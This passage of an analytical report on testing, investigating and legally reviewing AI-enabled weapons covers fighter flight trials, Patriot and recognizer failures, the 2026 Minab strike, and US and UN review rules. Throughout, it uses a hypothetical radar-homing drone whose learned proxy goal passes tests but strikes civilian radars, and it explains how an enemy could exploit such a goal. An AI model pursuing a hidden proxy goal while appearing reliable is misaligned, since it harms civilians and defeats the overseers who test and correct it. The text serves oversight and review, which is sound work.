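The main reply to the objection is that military staffs are adopting such models for planning, which also relies on written scenarios. Elbaum and Panter report that American national-security agencies have begun to use language models and that developers are building tools to help senior officials plan. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a George Mason University report, describes an exercise in which NATO defence attachés played a five-turn Arctic crisis against an AI-powered adversary, and experts judged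 whether it behaved as Russia might. Games can also influence policy without real stakes. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the 1983 American wargame Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and contributed to a shift away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

This reply is a reason to study the models' behaviour, but the rates in these games are not forecasts. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of nuclear decisions, so a model is more likely to influence a crisis through the options it gives a staff. Jensen and colleagues warn that a working system, with its own instructions, documents and tools, may behave differently from the models they tested. An armed force would need to test the system it plans to use.

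## Flight tests, field trials and combat incidents

Learned agents have controlled real fighter aircraft since December 2022, so engineers can compare how the agents behave in flight and in a simulator. Most of what armed forces and companies have published about these flights concerns safety and flying skill. The failures that writers on autonomous weapons cite most often come from hand-written rules, image recognizers and target databases rather than these agents.

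### The X-62A flights

The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test experimental control software in flight with pilots aboard. In early December 2022, teams from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme flew their AI agents in it over several days at Edwards Air Force Base in California. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the flights demonstrated that AI agents can control a full-scale fighter. Officials said the agents used machine learning but did not always name the training method. At least some were probably trained by reinforcement learning, since the programme grew out of the AlphaDogfight contest, which a reinforcement-learned agent had won.

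The aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, the month it first flew against a crewed F-16 (DefenseScoop, 2024). Edwards Air Force Base describes a gradual build-up from defensive manoeuvres to head-on engagements, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were a little over a second from meeting. These engagements were still far more cautious than the near-collisions of AlphaDogfight, whose winner had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe (Washington Times, 2024). The developers had therefore changed what they required of the agents, as well as moving them from a simulator to an aircraft.

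Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, DARPA's programme manager, said after the first flights that the team had met no major problems but had seen some differences from the simulated results. An official from a parallel programme, quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory, called it critical to fly trained agents to check for differences between simulation and flight. Engineers can measure and correct the poor flying that tends to result when an agent learns from a slightly inaccurate model of the aircraft, but a wrong goal need not make the agent fly any differently from how it did in simulation.

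Over the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The X-62A has a safety trip system that takes control away from an agent when the aircraft reaches set limits. This allowed the team to fly an agent, update it and fly it again within hours, and Defense News (2024) reports that engineers sometimes loaded new software during a flight. Because the software kept changing, the 21 flights did not test one fixed policy. Even 21 flights of a single policy without a failure would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 13% per flight.

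AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI agents off but never had to. This is reasonable evidence that the agents flew safely under test conditions. Officials declined to say how often the agents beat the human pilot, since the purpose of the flights was to show that such agents could be tested safely.

A win rate would be weak evidence of an agent's goal in any case. Against a single F-16, an agent that had learned to attack the enemy would fly the same way as one that had learned to attack the nearest aircraft. To tell them apart, the team would have needed a test in which a friendly aircraft sometimes flew closer to the agent than the enemy did, and these accounts don't describe one.

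Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A's front seat on 2 May 2024, according to the U.S. Air Force. He told reporters afterwards that he would trust this kind of AI to decide whether to launch weapons. A passenger can judge how well an agent manoeuvres, but a practice dogfight gives almost no evidence of how the agent would choose between targets.

### Centaur on the Gripen E

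The training method is clearer for Centaur, an air-combat agent built by the German company Helsing. Helsing (2025) says it trained the agent through self-play reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises against copies of itself. On 28 May and 3 June 2025, Centaur flew a Saab Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea, using data from the aircraft's own sensors to plan manoeuvres beyond visual range. It signalled when to fire, but the pilot decided whether to do so, and a safety pilot could take back control at any time.

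Saab (2025) reports three flights, the last against a real Gripen D. In that flight, the team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and at one point cut off the data that normally arrives from command and control. These changes tested for capability failure under distribution shift: whether Centaur still fought well from an unfamiliar position or with less information. The flight could not show whether Centaur would pick the right aircraft out of several, because it involved only one opponent and no bystanders.

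Accounts of the earlier flights differ. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* reported that the first two took place "via a simulator" and that a pilot followed Centaur's commands in the third. According to Saab's statement, which Breaking Defense also reported, the aircraft handed control to Centaur, and a project official told Janes that the Gripen E took off with the agent aboard on 28 May. Most likely, the first two flights were real but used a simulated opponent. If so, Centaur faced a human adversary, who could do things that no copy of Centaur had ever done, in only one of the three flights.

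Helsing claims that Centaur gains decades of virtual experience in as little as 24 hours and already has "human-level capabilities" in controlling aircraft. Neither company's announcement gives the results of the engagements. The variety of practice also matters more here than the amount, since the CoinRun agents practiced extensively and still ran past the coin.

Saab and Helsing planned more flights for the rest of 2025. In the United States, Lockheed Martin has since flown AI software aboard the X-62A in missile-evasion tests, described in BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests*. Students at the test pilot school helped define the threats and evaluate the software's decisions. These tests again measured skill and did not require the software to choose a target.

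### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March they hit a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and on 2 April a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Patriot classified objects by features such as speed and flight path, using rules that engineers had written rather than behaviour learned from reward or examples. The system misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

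The British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found several causes. The classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, which made them too broad for the threat in Iraq. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused on recognizing threats rather than false alarms.

In 2005, a US Defense Science Board task force also blamed a mismatch between Patriot's design and the conditions of the war. Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq its batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

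Suppose, for illustration, that the rules mistake one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. In a war with 1,000 enemy missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties, about four of the 1,004 objects that Patriot classifies as missiles would be friendly aircraft, or 0.4%. With only nine enemy missiles and the same number of sorties, friendly aircraft would make up nearly a third of the objects classified as missiles. An operator who learned to trust these classifications in the first war would trust them far too much in the second, even though the software's error rate is the same.

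The shootdowns were misclassifications, made worse by human and organizational failures. They are relevant to learned policies because the danger of a proxy goal also depends on how often the system encounters scenes where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different actions. The radar drone's preference for strong signals became dangerous only when such scenes became common.

### Two recognizers outside their training data

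In 2021, the news site Defense One reported that Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force had described an experimental target recognizer that failed in this way. Its developers had trained it to find a single surface-to-surface missile in images taken at an oblique angle, then gave it images of several missiles taken from almost directly overhead. It was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence suggested a rate of 90%.

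This was a capability failure under distribution shift. Simpson gave only rough figures, but the gap between confidence and accuracy matters because a common safeguard is to have people check uncertain cases. If a force sent every identification below 80% confidence to a human analyst, the analyst would see none from a recognizer that always reported 90% confidence, even if three quarters of its answers were wrong. A learned policy that competently pursued a proxy goal might also report no uncertainty, since the situation need not appear unfamiliar.

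In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes how a system for detecting people failed a test. Engineers working with DARPA spent six days training it on a group of Marines who walked around in front of it. They then placed it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree.

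The system had been trained on people walking, and it failed to recognize people who did something else. This too was a recognition error, but the Marines needed no special equipment or knowledge of machine learning to defeat the system. They only had to guess what the engineers had left out. An enemy who watched a learned weapon for long enough could look for its proxy goal in the same way, for example by moving decoys and recording which ones the weapon attacked.

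### AI in the 2026 Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven, a Palantir platform, combines satellite images, radar data and other intelligence. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

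Other reports describe a smaller role for Claude. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that language models scan and summarize documents, while Maven can suggest targets and help rank them. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article republished by the Oman Observer, states that Claude does not directly create targets.

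On the first day, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children, although reported totals vary. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible. Early reporting pointed to a human mistake made long before the strike, with The Washington Post (2026) describing a probable intelligence error on the target list.

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said the school stood within a Revolutionary Guard compound that had probably been on a target list for years. They said satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public information identified the school, but analysts either missed these signs or failed to update the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been less likely to make this error, because software could have compared old images with new ones. Reviewers could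 have requested such a comparison, but it is unclear whether they did.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a later CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for the sake of speed. In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the strike was a war crime. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports the mission's finding that the United States acted on intelligence that a senior commander was at the site but did not adequately verify it, which the mission called reckless.

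AI's role in the strike remains unsettled. American investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing tools were to blame, according to the New York Times article. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. According to O'Connor, media reports attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Over-reliance would be a failure by the people who used the software, and could occur even if the software pursued no goal.

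The public evidence therefore suggests that Minab was a failure of intelligence and verification. None of these accounts describes a reinforcement-learned policy choosing the school. Claude's training includes reinforcement learning, so a learned goal could in principle have affected how it summarized a document, but nobody has published evidence that this happened.

AI could still have contributed in another way. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but that such systems can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make decisions. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, similarly told O'Connor that, in his experience, civilian casualties often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and AI that copies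 existing procedures can make the same errors faster. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September also warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official, criticized the campaign's aims more than its software. He told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. This resembles reward misspecification, with the number of targets struck as the faulty measure, but commanders chose that measure themselves.

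### What incident records can prove

The Minab strike has received far more scrutiny than most, yet basic facts about it are still secret. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the military completed two stages of its damage assessment within a week, but that by July leaders had not ordered the third, a standard review of the intelligence behind the strike. The Associated Press (2026) found no final accounting more than 120 days after the strike, although the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of a school.

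Even a full account of an incident may not identify a single cause. At Minab, a current database, a reviewer who heeded the alerts or a slower schedule might each have prevented the strike. Knowing that a force used AI does not identify the cause either. The magazine Prospect reports that Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties, confirmed the use of AI targeting in a 2024 US strike in Iraq that killed a student, but the error could have come from a recognizer, old data or an analyst.

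Investigators had one advantage in the Patriot cases, which was that they could read the rules. They could see that the criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad. A learned policy has no such list of criteria, so investigators would have to work out what it was following from its behaviour. For that, they would need a log containing:

- the exact version of the policy, stored so that engineers can run it again
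- everything the policy received at each step, including labels, confidence levels and gaps in the data
- every target it could have chosen, with any scores it calculated for them
- the orders and approvals people gave, what they saw on their screens and how long they had to decide
- any occasion on which a safety monitor overrode the policy
- what was really at the site, as established afterwards

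Investigators would need to know which version of the policy was running, because developers may update it between sorties, as the X-62A team did. To rule out reward misspecification, they would also need the reward function and a description of the training scenes, neither of which would be in a weapon's log.

With all this, engineers could replay the incident and change one input at a time. For the radar drone that destroyed an airport's radar, they could first keep the labels and make the air-defence radar's signal the stronger of the two, then restore the original signals and swap the labels. If the drone switched targets in the first replay but not in the second, it would be following signal strength.

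| What the records show | Most likely failure |
|---|---|
| The recognizer labelled the airport's radar as air defence, and the policy attacks whatever has that label | Misclassification |
| The label was correct, but the reward in training also counted civilian radars | Reward misspecification |
| The label and reward were correct, and the drone follows signal strength in replays | Goal misgeneralization |
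| The drone chose the air-defence radar but lost control and hit the airport | Capability failure |
| An operator designated the airport's radar | Human error |

One pair of replays would not be conclusive, because the airport's radar might also have been the nearest, the highest or the only one rotating. Engineers would have to vary each of these separately. There would be no label to record if a single neural network turned raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Investigators might then be unable to tell whether the network had misidentified the airport's radar as military or had learned a goal that did not distinguish between military and civilian radars.

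Physical problems could also prevent an investigation. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its own log, and jamming could stop it from transmitting the data first.

Finally, forces mostly investigate strikes that go visibly wrong. A drone that had learned a proxy goal would still hit the right target whenever the proxy matched the intended goal, and those strikes would be recorded as successes. Lewis argues that militaries cannot tell whether their AI tools help or harm unless they assess the effects of operations that used them. To find a proxy goal, they would also have to replay some successful strikes and check whether the drone had chosen the target for the right reason.

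## Legal and policy review before fielding

A weapons review is the legal or policy examination of a weapon before a state develops, acquires or fields it. Unlike an investigation that replays a strike, it happens early enough to prevent the damage. But reviewers seldom operate the weapon themselves. They mostly read descriptions of it, plans for its use and other people's test results.

### What Article 36 requires

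The main international duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other international law that binds that state. More than 170 states are parties, including Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel and India are not, although the United States reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy.

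Article 36 does not specify who should conduct the review, what evidence they need or how reliable a weapon must be. States do not have to publish the results. Only around 20 states are publicly known to have a regular review procedure, and it is unclear how many of the others review their weapons informally and how many do not review them at all.

Reviewers usually check whether a treaty bans the weapon and whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering. They also check whether a force can direct it at a military target and limit its effects, and learned behaviour matters most to these last two questions.

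The diplomats who negotiated the Protocol limited this inquiry to a weapon's "normal or expected use". A state need not foresee every misuse, because soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. For a rifle, the line is fairly clear, because the reviewer establishes how it shoots and the soldier is responsible for what it is pointed at. An autonomous weapon helps select the target, so target selection is part of its normal use. If a commander launches the radar drone exactly as the manual directs and it destroys an airport's radar, that strike is a result of normal use.

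It is less clear which conditions reviewers should expect. The radar drone's developers might describe its normal use as attacks on batteries in open country, where it nearly always picks the right target. A reviewer who accepted this description would probably approve the drone, but one who expected the force to use it near cities would find almost no relevant evidence in the same record. The phrase "in some or all circumstances" supports the more demanding approach, because it means reviewers should look for the circumstances in which a weapon would be unlawful, even if it is lawful elsewhere. They can then approve the weapon with restrictions.

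Lawyers generally agree that a state should review a weapon again after a significant modification. Retraining can change which targets a policy selects without changing the hardware, so a state that looked only for new warheads or sensors would miss this change.

### Which American weapons need senior approval

The United States has a second, more detailed process for autonomy. The Congressional Research Service (2026) traces it to November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense reissued the directive in January 2023. Under that version, officials decide whether a weapon needs senior approval roughly as follows:

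1. They check that it is a weapon system. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, mines, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons, so it does not reach software that only recommends targets.
2. They ask who selects the targets. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not.
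3. They check for an exemption, which depends mainly on what the weapon is for.
4. They check whether an earlier approval already covers it.

The second step confirms that the radar drone is autonomous, because an operator who tells it to attack any air-defence radar in an area has chosen a type of target rather than a specific group of targets.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior approval, as are weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt if they defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles against equipment such as missiles. A Patriot battery defending a base would probably qualify, even though Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. This exemption is understandable, since a person may have only seconds to respond to a missile attack, but it means that senior officials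 might never examine a system with a record of fatal errors.

The rule for semi-autonomous weapons also depends on how the designers intend the weapon to function. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons that can act autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because policy restricts their use. A learned policy inside such a weapon could still have a proxy goal, which would matter more if the force later relaxed the restriction. The directive, however, requires senior approval before a commander uses the weapon without that restriction.

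*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes a broader definition that would treat the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Reviewers could then examine a recognizer, a planning aid and a drone together. This would help with faults caused by interactions between components, but it could also make each review much larger.

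### Two approvals and a waiver

A weapon that needs senior review goes through it twice, before formal development and before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both review panels. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first review, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins them for the second. A working group that includes lawyers and testing officials supports both panels.

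| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | The design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | People can use the weapon with appropriate care and within the law |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | The tests have assessed performance under those conditions |
| Correction | The design minimizes the probability and consequences of failures | Testers have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
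| Changing conditions | The weapon stays within set limits of time and place, or stops or asks an operator | Monitoring exists for changes in environment, data and use |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

The directive's definitions are broad enough to include goal misgeneralization, although none of these requirements mentions it. The directive defines a failure as any inability to perform as intended or designed, including one caused by decoys or unanticipated battlefield situations. It defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, which would include the strike on the airport.

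The directive is vaguer about human control, requiring designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version explains what level is appropriate or who decides. This flexibility lets officials treat a missile defence battery differently from a drone that searches for targets over a city. It also lets a programme office argue that the decision to launch the radar drone is enough human judgment, even though the person launching it does not know which radar it will select.

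In cases of urgent military need, any official on the two panels can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior reviews. The department must still test the weapon and review its legality. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* adds a section to the permanent law on the armed forces that requires the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress of waivers. Legislators can then ask why a weapon did not go through senior review. The notifications would not cover exempt weapons, and if a future directive narrowed the list of weapons that need review, there would be fewer waivers to report.

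The public has little information about how these reviews work in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the panels have considered a weapon with a reinforcement-learned policy, or what they asked about it.

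### Testing before and after changes

The directive requires testing of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those exempt from senior review. Programmes must verify that a system meets its specification and validate that it does what its users need. They must also test it under realistic conditions, both during development and in operational trials, against adversaries who adapt and use feasible countermeasures.

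The most useful requirement for detecting a proxy goal is probably that testing include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". A tester could reasonably read this as an instruction to check what the radar drone follows when signal strength and radar type conflict. The requirement that testing confirm the AI is robust "according to design requirements" gives less protection. If the design requirements specify a hit rate in open country, a drone that follows the strongest signal can meet them.

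After initial operational testing, engineers must test further changes to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features. They must also identify any new operating state, such as a new search mode, and may have to test it separately. Retraining might alter the radar drone's choice of targets without adding a mode, since the drone would still search, approach and attack. Testers would have reason to check for such a change only if the programme counted telling civilian radars from military ones as a critical safety feature.

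A previously approved weapon needs new senior reviews if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures now "substantially differ" from those the panels approved. Moving the radar drone from desert to city should qualify. Small software updates are harder to judge. If engineers updated a fielded policy as often as the X-62A team updated its agents, the policy could end up very different from the approved one even if no single update looked substantial.

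### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that.

The administration argues that its predecessors slowed the adoption of AI with undue bureaucracy while competitors developed autonomous systems with little regard for oversight. The memorandum tells national-security agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that AI can protect troops and make operations more precise, and that commanders will remain accountable. The case for faster review has some merit. A slow review can leave a force using an older weapon that hits more civilians, and a panel that takes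 two years may approve a policy that engineers have since replaced. But it is hard to tell an unnecessary barrier from the only step at which anyone would have tested the radar drone near an airport.

The memorandum also requires testing and requires AI systems to be robust and steerable. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions, and steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives". These definitions are close to the distinction between capability and goals, and under them the radar drone is fairly robust but not steerable. The memorandum does not specify how to measure steerability, although it orders agencies to submit standard testing methods within 120 days.

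A further provision requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help reviewers by preventing a supplier from quietly replacing a reviewed policy with a retrained one.

Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum (Gallego, 2026). He warned that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on friendly forces and civilians, and that an incident on an ally's territory could cost the United States access to bases there. He said adversaries might therefore provoke such incidents by manipulating weapons the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. He asked six questions, including how the department would balance rapid adoption against this threat.

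An enemy who knew that the radar drone targets the strongest emitter could manipulate it without hacking it or building a decoy. The enemy could switch off the military radars near an ally's airport, leaving the civilian radar as the strongest emitter.

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official responded to such concerns by saying that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's text does not support this, since it provides for weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention and requires only appropriate human judgment. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, gave a better reply. He told NOTUS that he was less worried about the update because he trusted the military to prioritize reliability, although he wanted Congress to protect the human role in law.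 Commanders do have strong reasons to reject an unreliable weapon, but a drone with a proxy goal can look very reliable until conditions change.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. No revised text appears to be public as of 5 December 2026, so the January 2023 version remains the latest that outsiders can read. The Pentagon may have completed a revision without releasing it, or it may have missed the deadline. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a report from 2 December, describes plans for a headquarters that would bring together the military's drone efforts and be partly operational by October 2027. The report gives no sign of a new directive, and its milestones concern guidance to the forces, robotics careers, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander. It is therefore unknown whether the revision keeps the two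 approvals, changes the exemptions or weakens the testing requirements.

### The Senate's provisions

Congress could make the reviews harder to remove by putting them into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would write the existing review process into statute and set criteria for verification, validation, testing and evaluation. It would also require means for operators to supervise and stop weapons, and establish a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

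The bill would also require systems to keep records of target-selection data and logic. The data would help investigators replay a strike. The logic is harder to record for a learned policy, which has no written criteria, so a programme might have to store the network itself.

According to Liang, the House version tells the Pentagon to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves more of the detail to the department. This would let officials adjust the rules as the technology changes. That flexibility matters to legislators such as Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, who told NOTUS that innovations could make a policy outdated within six months. But a requirement to test weapons where their targets and civilian objects look alike would not become outdated so quickly.

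The provisions were not yet law in late October. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging legislators to include strong safeguards in the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Four days later, Price (2026) reported in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* that Congress was considering at least some safeguards.

### Predictability in the UN talks

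Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014 without producing a treaty. The talks work by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement that most others want. In 2019, participating states endorsed non-binding principles. One of them makes risk assessment and mitigation part of designing, testing and deploying weapons, but it doesn't set a maximum failure rate or require a particular type of test.

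Much of the disagreement concerns human control. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, reports that 42 states issued a joint statement in September 2025 calling for "meaningful human control". Australia did not join them. How this would affect a weapon like the radar drone depends on what the phrase means in practice. A person who had to approve each target could notice that the drone had chosen an airport, but if approving the mission were enough, the proxy goal would be as dangerous as before.

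The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This proposal comes closer to addressing the problem of learned goals, but predictability depends on what the observer knows. The radar drone behaves consistently, and anyone who knew that it followed the strongest signal could predict the strike on the airport. Its developers would make the wrong prediction because they believed it had learned something else. A treaty that required predictability would therefore need to make developers demonstrate it in conditions that differ from training, not just report consistent results.

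### The radar drone under review

Suppose the radar drone goes through both processes. Asking whether a treaty bans it would not reveal its wrong goal, because no treaty bans small explosive drones or radar-homing weapons as such. Classifying it as autonomous would send it to the senior panels but would not reveal the wrong goal either. Four later questions are more likely to reveal it.

| Question | Likely evidence | Could the wrong goal surface? |
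|---|---|---|
| Does the design account for risks to non-targets? | The reward and the plan for the simulator | Not yet, but reviewers could see the conditions that produce it |
| Do the tests include realistic conditions and enemy action? | Hit rates, mainly from open country | Yes, if strong civilian emitters or decoys are present |
| Does the expected use match the tested use? | The plan for using the drone and the test report | As missing evidence, not as an observed failure |
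| Has the environment changed since approval? | Monitoring reports from units | Yes, if a move near cities leads to new tests |

Reviewers face the first question before formal development, when the final trained policy may not exist. They could still read the reward function and notice that it includes no penalty for civilian damage. They could also ask which civilian emitters the simulator contains and how often one of them is the strongest emitter in a scene. Adding airport scenes then would cost much less than retraining and retesting a finished weapon.

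Reviewers would have test results by the second review, but these could be misleading. Suppose the testers run 200 trials using the same mix of scenes as in training, where one in 1,000 is distinguishing. The chance that none of the 200 is distinguishing is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, so the drone would probably choose correctly every time. If one such scene did occur, the drone would score 199 out of 200, and reviewers might attribute the miss to chance. The testers would need about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of including at least one distinguishing scene. Twenty trials with an air-defence radar and a stronger airport radar both in range would be far more informative, because the drone would attack the airport in nearly all of them.

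A reviewer doesn't need to understand neural networks to compare the drone's expected use with its tested use. The two documents would show that the drone was expected to operate near cities but had hardly been tested there. This would be a good reason to withhold approval for use near cities until somebody had tested it there, though it would not prove that the drone had a wrong goal.

### Evidence that reviewers do not produce

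Critics can argue that weapons reviews depend on data from people who want the weapon approved. Lawyers and senior officials do not run the trials. Developers choose most of the training scenes, programme offices help to plan the tests, and the summary that reaches the panel may contain only a single hit rate. The American process partly guards against this by having other officials help oversee and evaluate tests. However, the Under Secretary who oversees developmental testing sits on the first panel but not the second, where the results matter most, although that office has a representative in the working group.

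Reviewers can demand more evidence or refuse approval. Under the directive, senior officials must verify that test plans are in place before development begins, so they can insist on particular trials while changes are still easy. Using this power well requires some idea of what to look for, and a lawyer who has never heard of proxy goals is unlikely to ask for the trials beside an airport.

Even without guessing the exact proxy, reviewers could ask the developers which features nearly always accompanied the correct target in training, and what the weapon did when each feature was absent or belonged to something else. For the radar drone, these features would probably include signal strength, open terrain and other emitters nearby. The developers might leave some out, but the questions would make it harder for them to present a hit rate as evidence of the drone's goal.

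Reviewers can also attach conditions of use, such as approving the radar drone only for areas like those in its tests. That condition would keep the drone away from airports even if nobody knew about its tendency to select strong signals. This is the strongest part of the reply because it limits harm from proxy goals that testing missed.

Conditions on use work only if they describe the danger correctly. "Open country only" would not protect a weather radar on a remote hill, and a commander may not know about every civilian transmitter in range. An enemy can also change which emitter is strongest after launch. Requiring an operator to confirm each target would protect against a much wider range of proxy goals, if the operator had good information and enough time. But the drone would then be semi-autonomous and could not attack when jamming cut its radio link, which may be why the force wanted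 an autonomous drone.

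## What the testing rules require

Weapons reviewers get most of their evidence about a weapon's behaviour from testers. The United States has a detailed manual on operational testing of AI-enabled weapons, but it excludes reinforcement learning. The military must still test a weapon like the radar drone under more general rules. Two government guidebooks also advise on testing learned systems, but programmes do not have to follow them.

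### From developmental to operational testing

American weapons usually go through two main kinds of testing. During developmental testing, contractors and government engineers look for design faults before initial production or deployment. Before full-rate production begins, government testers carry out operational testing to assess whether the weapon is effective and suitable in realistic conditions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes both in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). The report also covers live-fire testing, which examines how well a weapon survives attack and how lethal it is.

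The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing and approves the test strategy for some of the largest programmes. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads an independent Pentagon office, oversees operational and live-fire testing. By law, the Director must approve the operational test plans of major defence programmes. The military services' own test organizations write the plans and run the trials. Another official, the milestone decision authority, then decides whether a programme may move to its next stage.

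The radar drone might be too cheap to count as a major programme, but the Director could still put it on the office's oversight list. If the Director didn't, the service that wanted the drone would largely judge for itself whether the operational tests were good enough.

### Four datasets and an independent test

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on 9 December 2024. It sets out how to conduct operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and distinguishes four kinds of dataset:

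| Dataset | Purpose | Relation to the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers train the model on it | – |
| Validation | Developers check learning and tune settings | From the same population |
| Test | Developers and testers assess the finished model | May come from the same population |
| Independent test | Testers assess operational performance | No examples in common, and hidden from the developers |

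The independent test set is the most useful of these for finding a proxy goal. It must represent real operations, allow for false or misleading inputs, and include out-of-distribution examples, which differ from those in training. The developers never see it, so they cannot tune the model to pass it. According to the manual, the set should become more comprehensive over time, so testers could add city scenes if a force decided to use the radar drone near cities.

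However, "out-of-distribution" is a broad category. A test set with heavy rain, unfamiliar jamming and a new type of air-defence radar would differ from the drone's training, but it would reveal the wrong goal only if a civilian radar was sometimes the strongest emitter.

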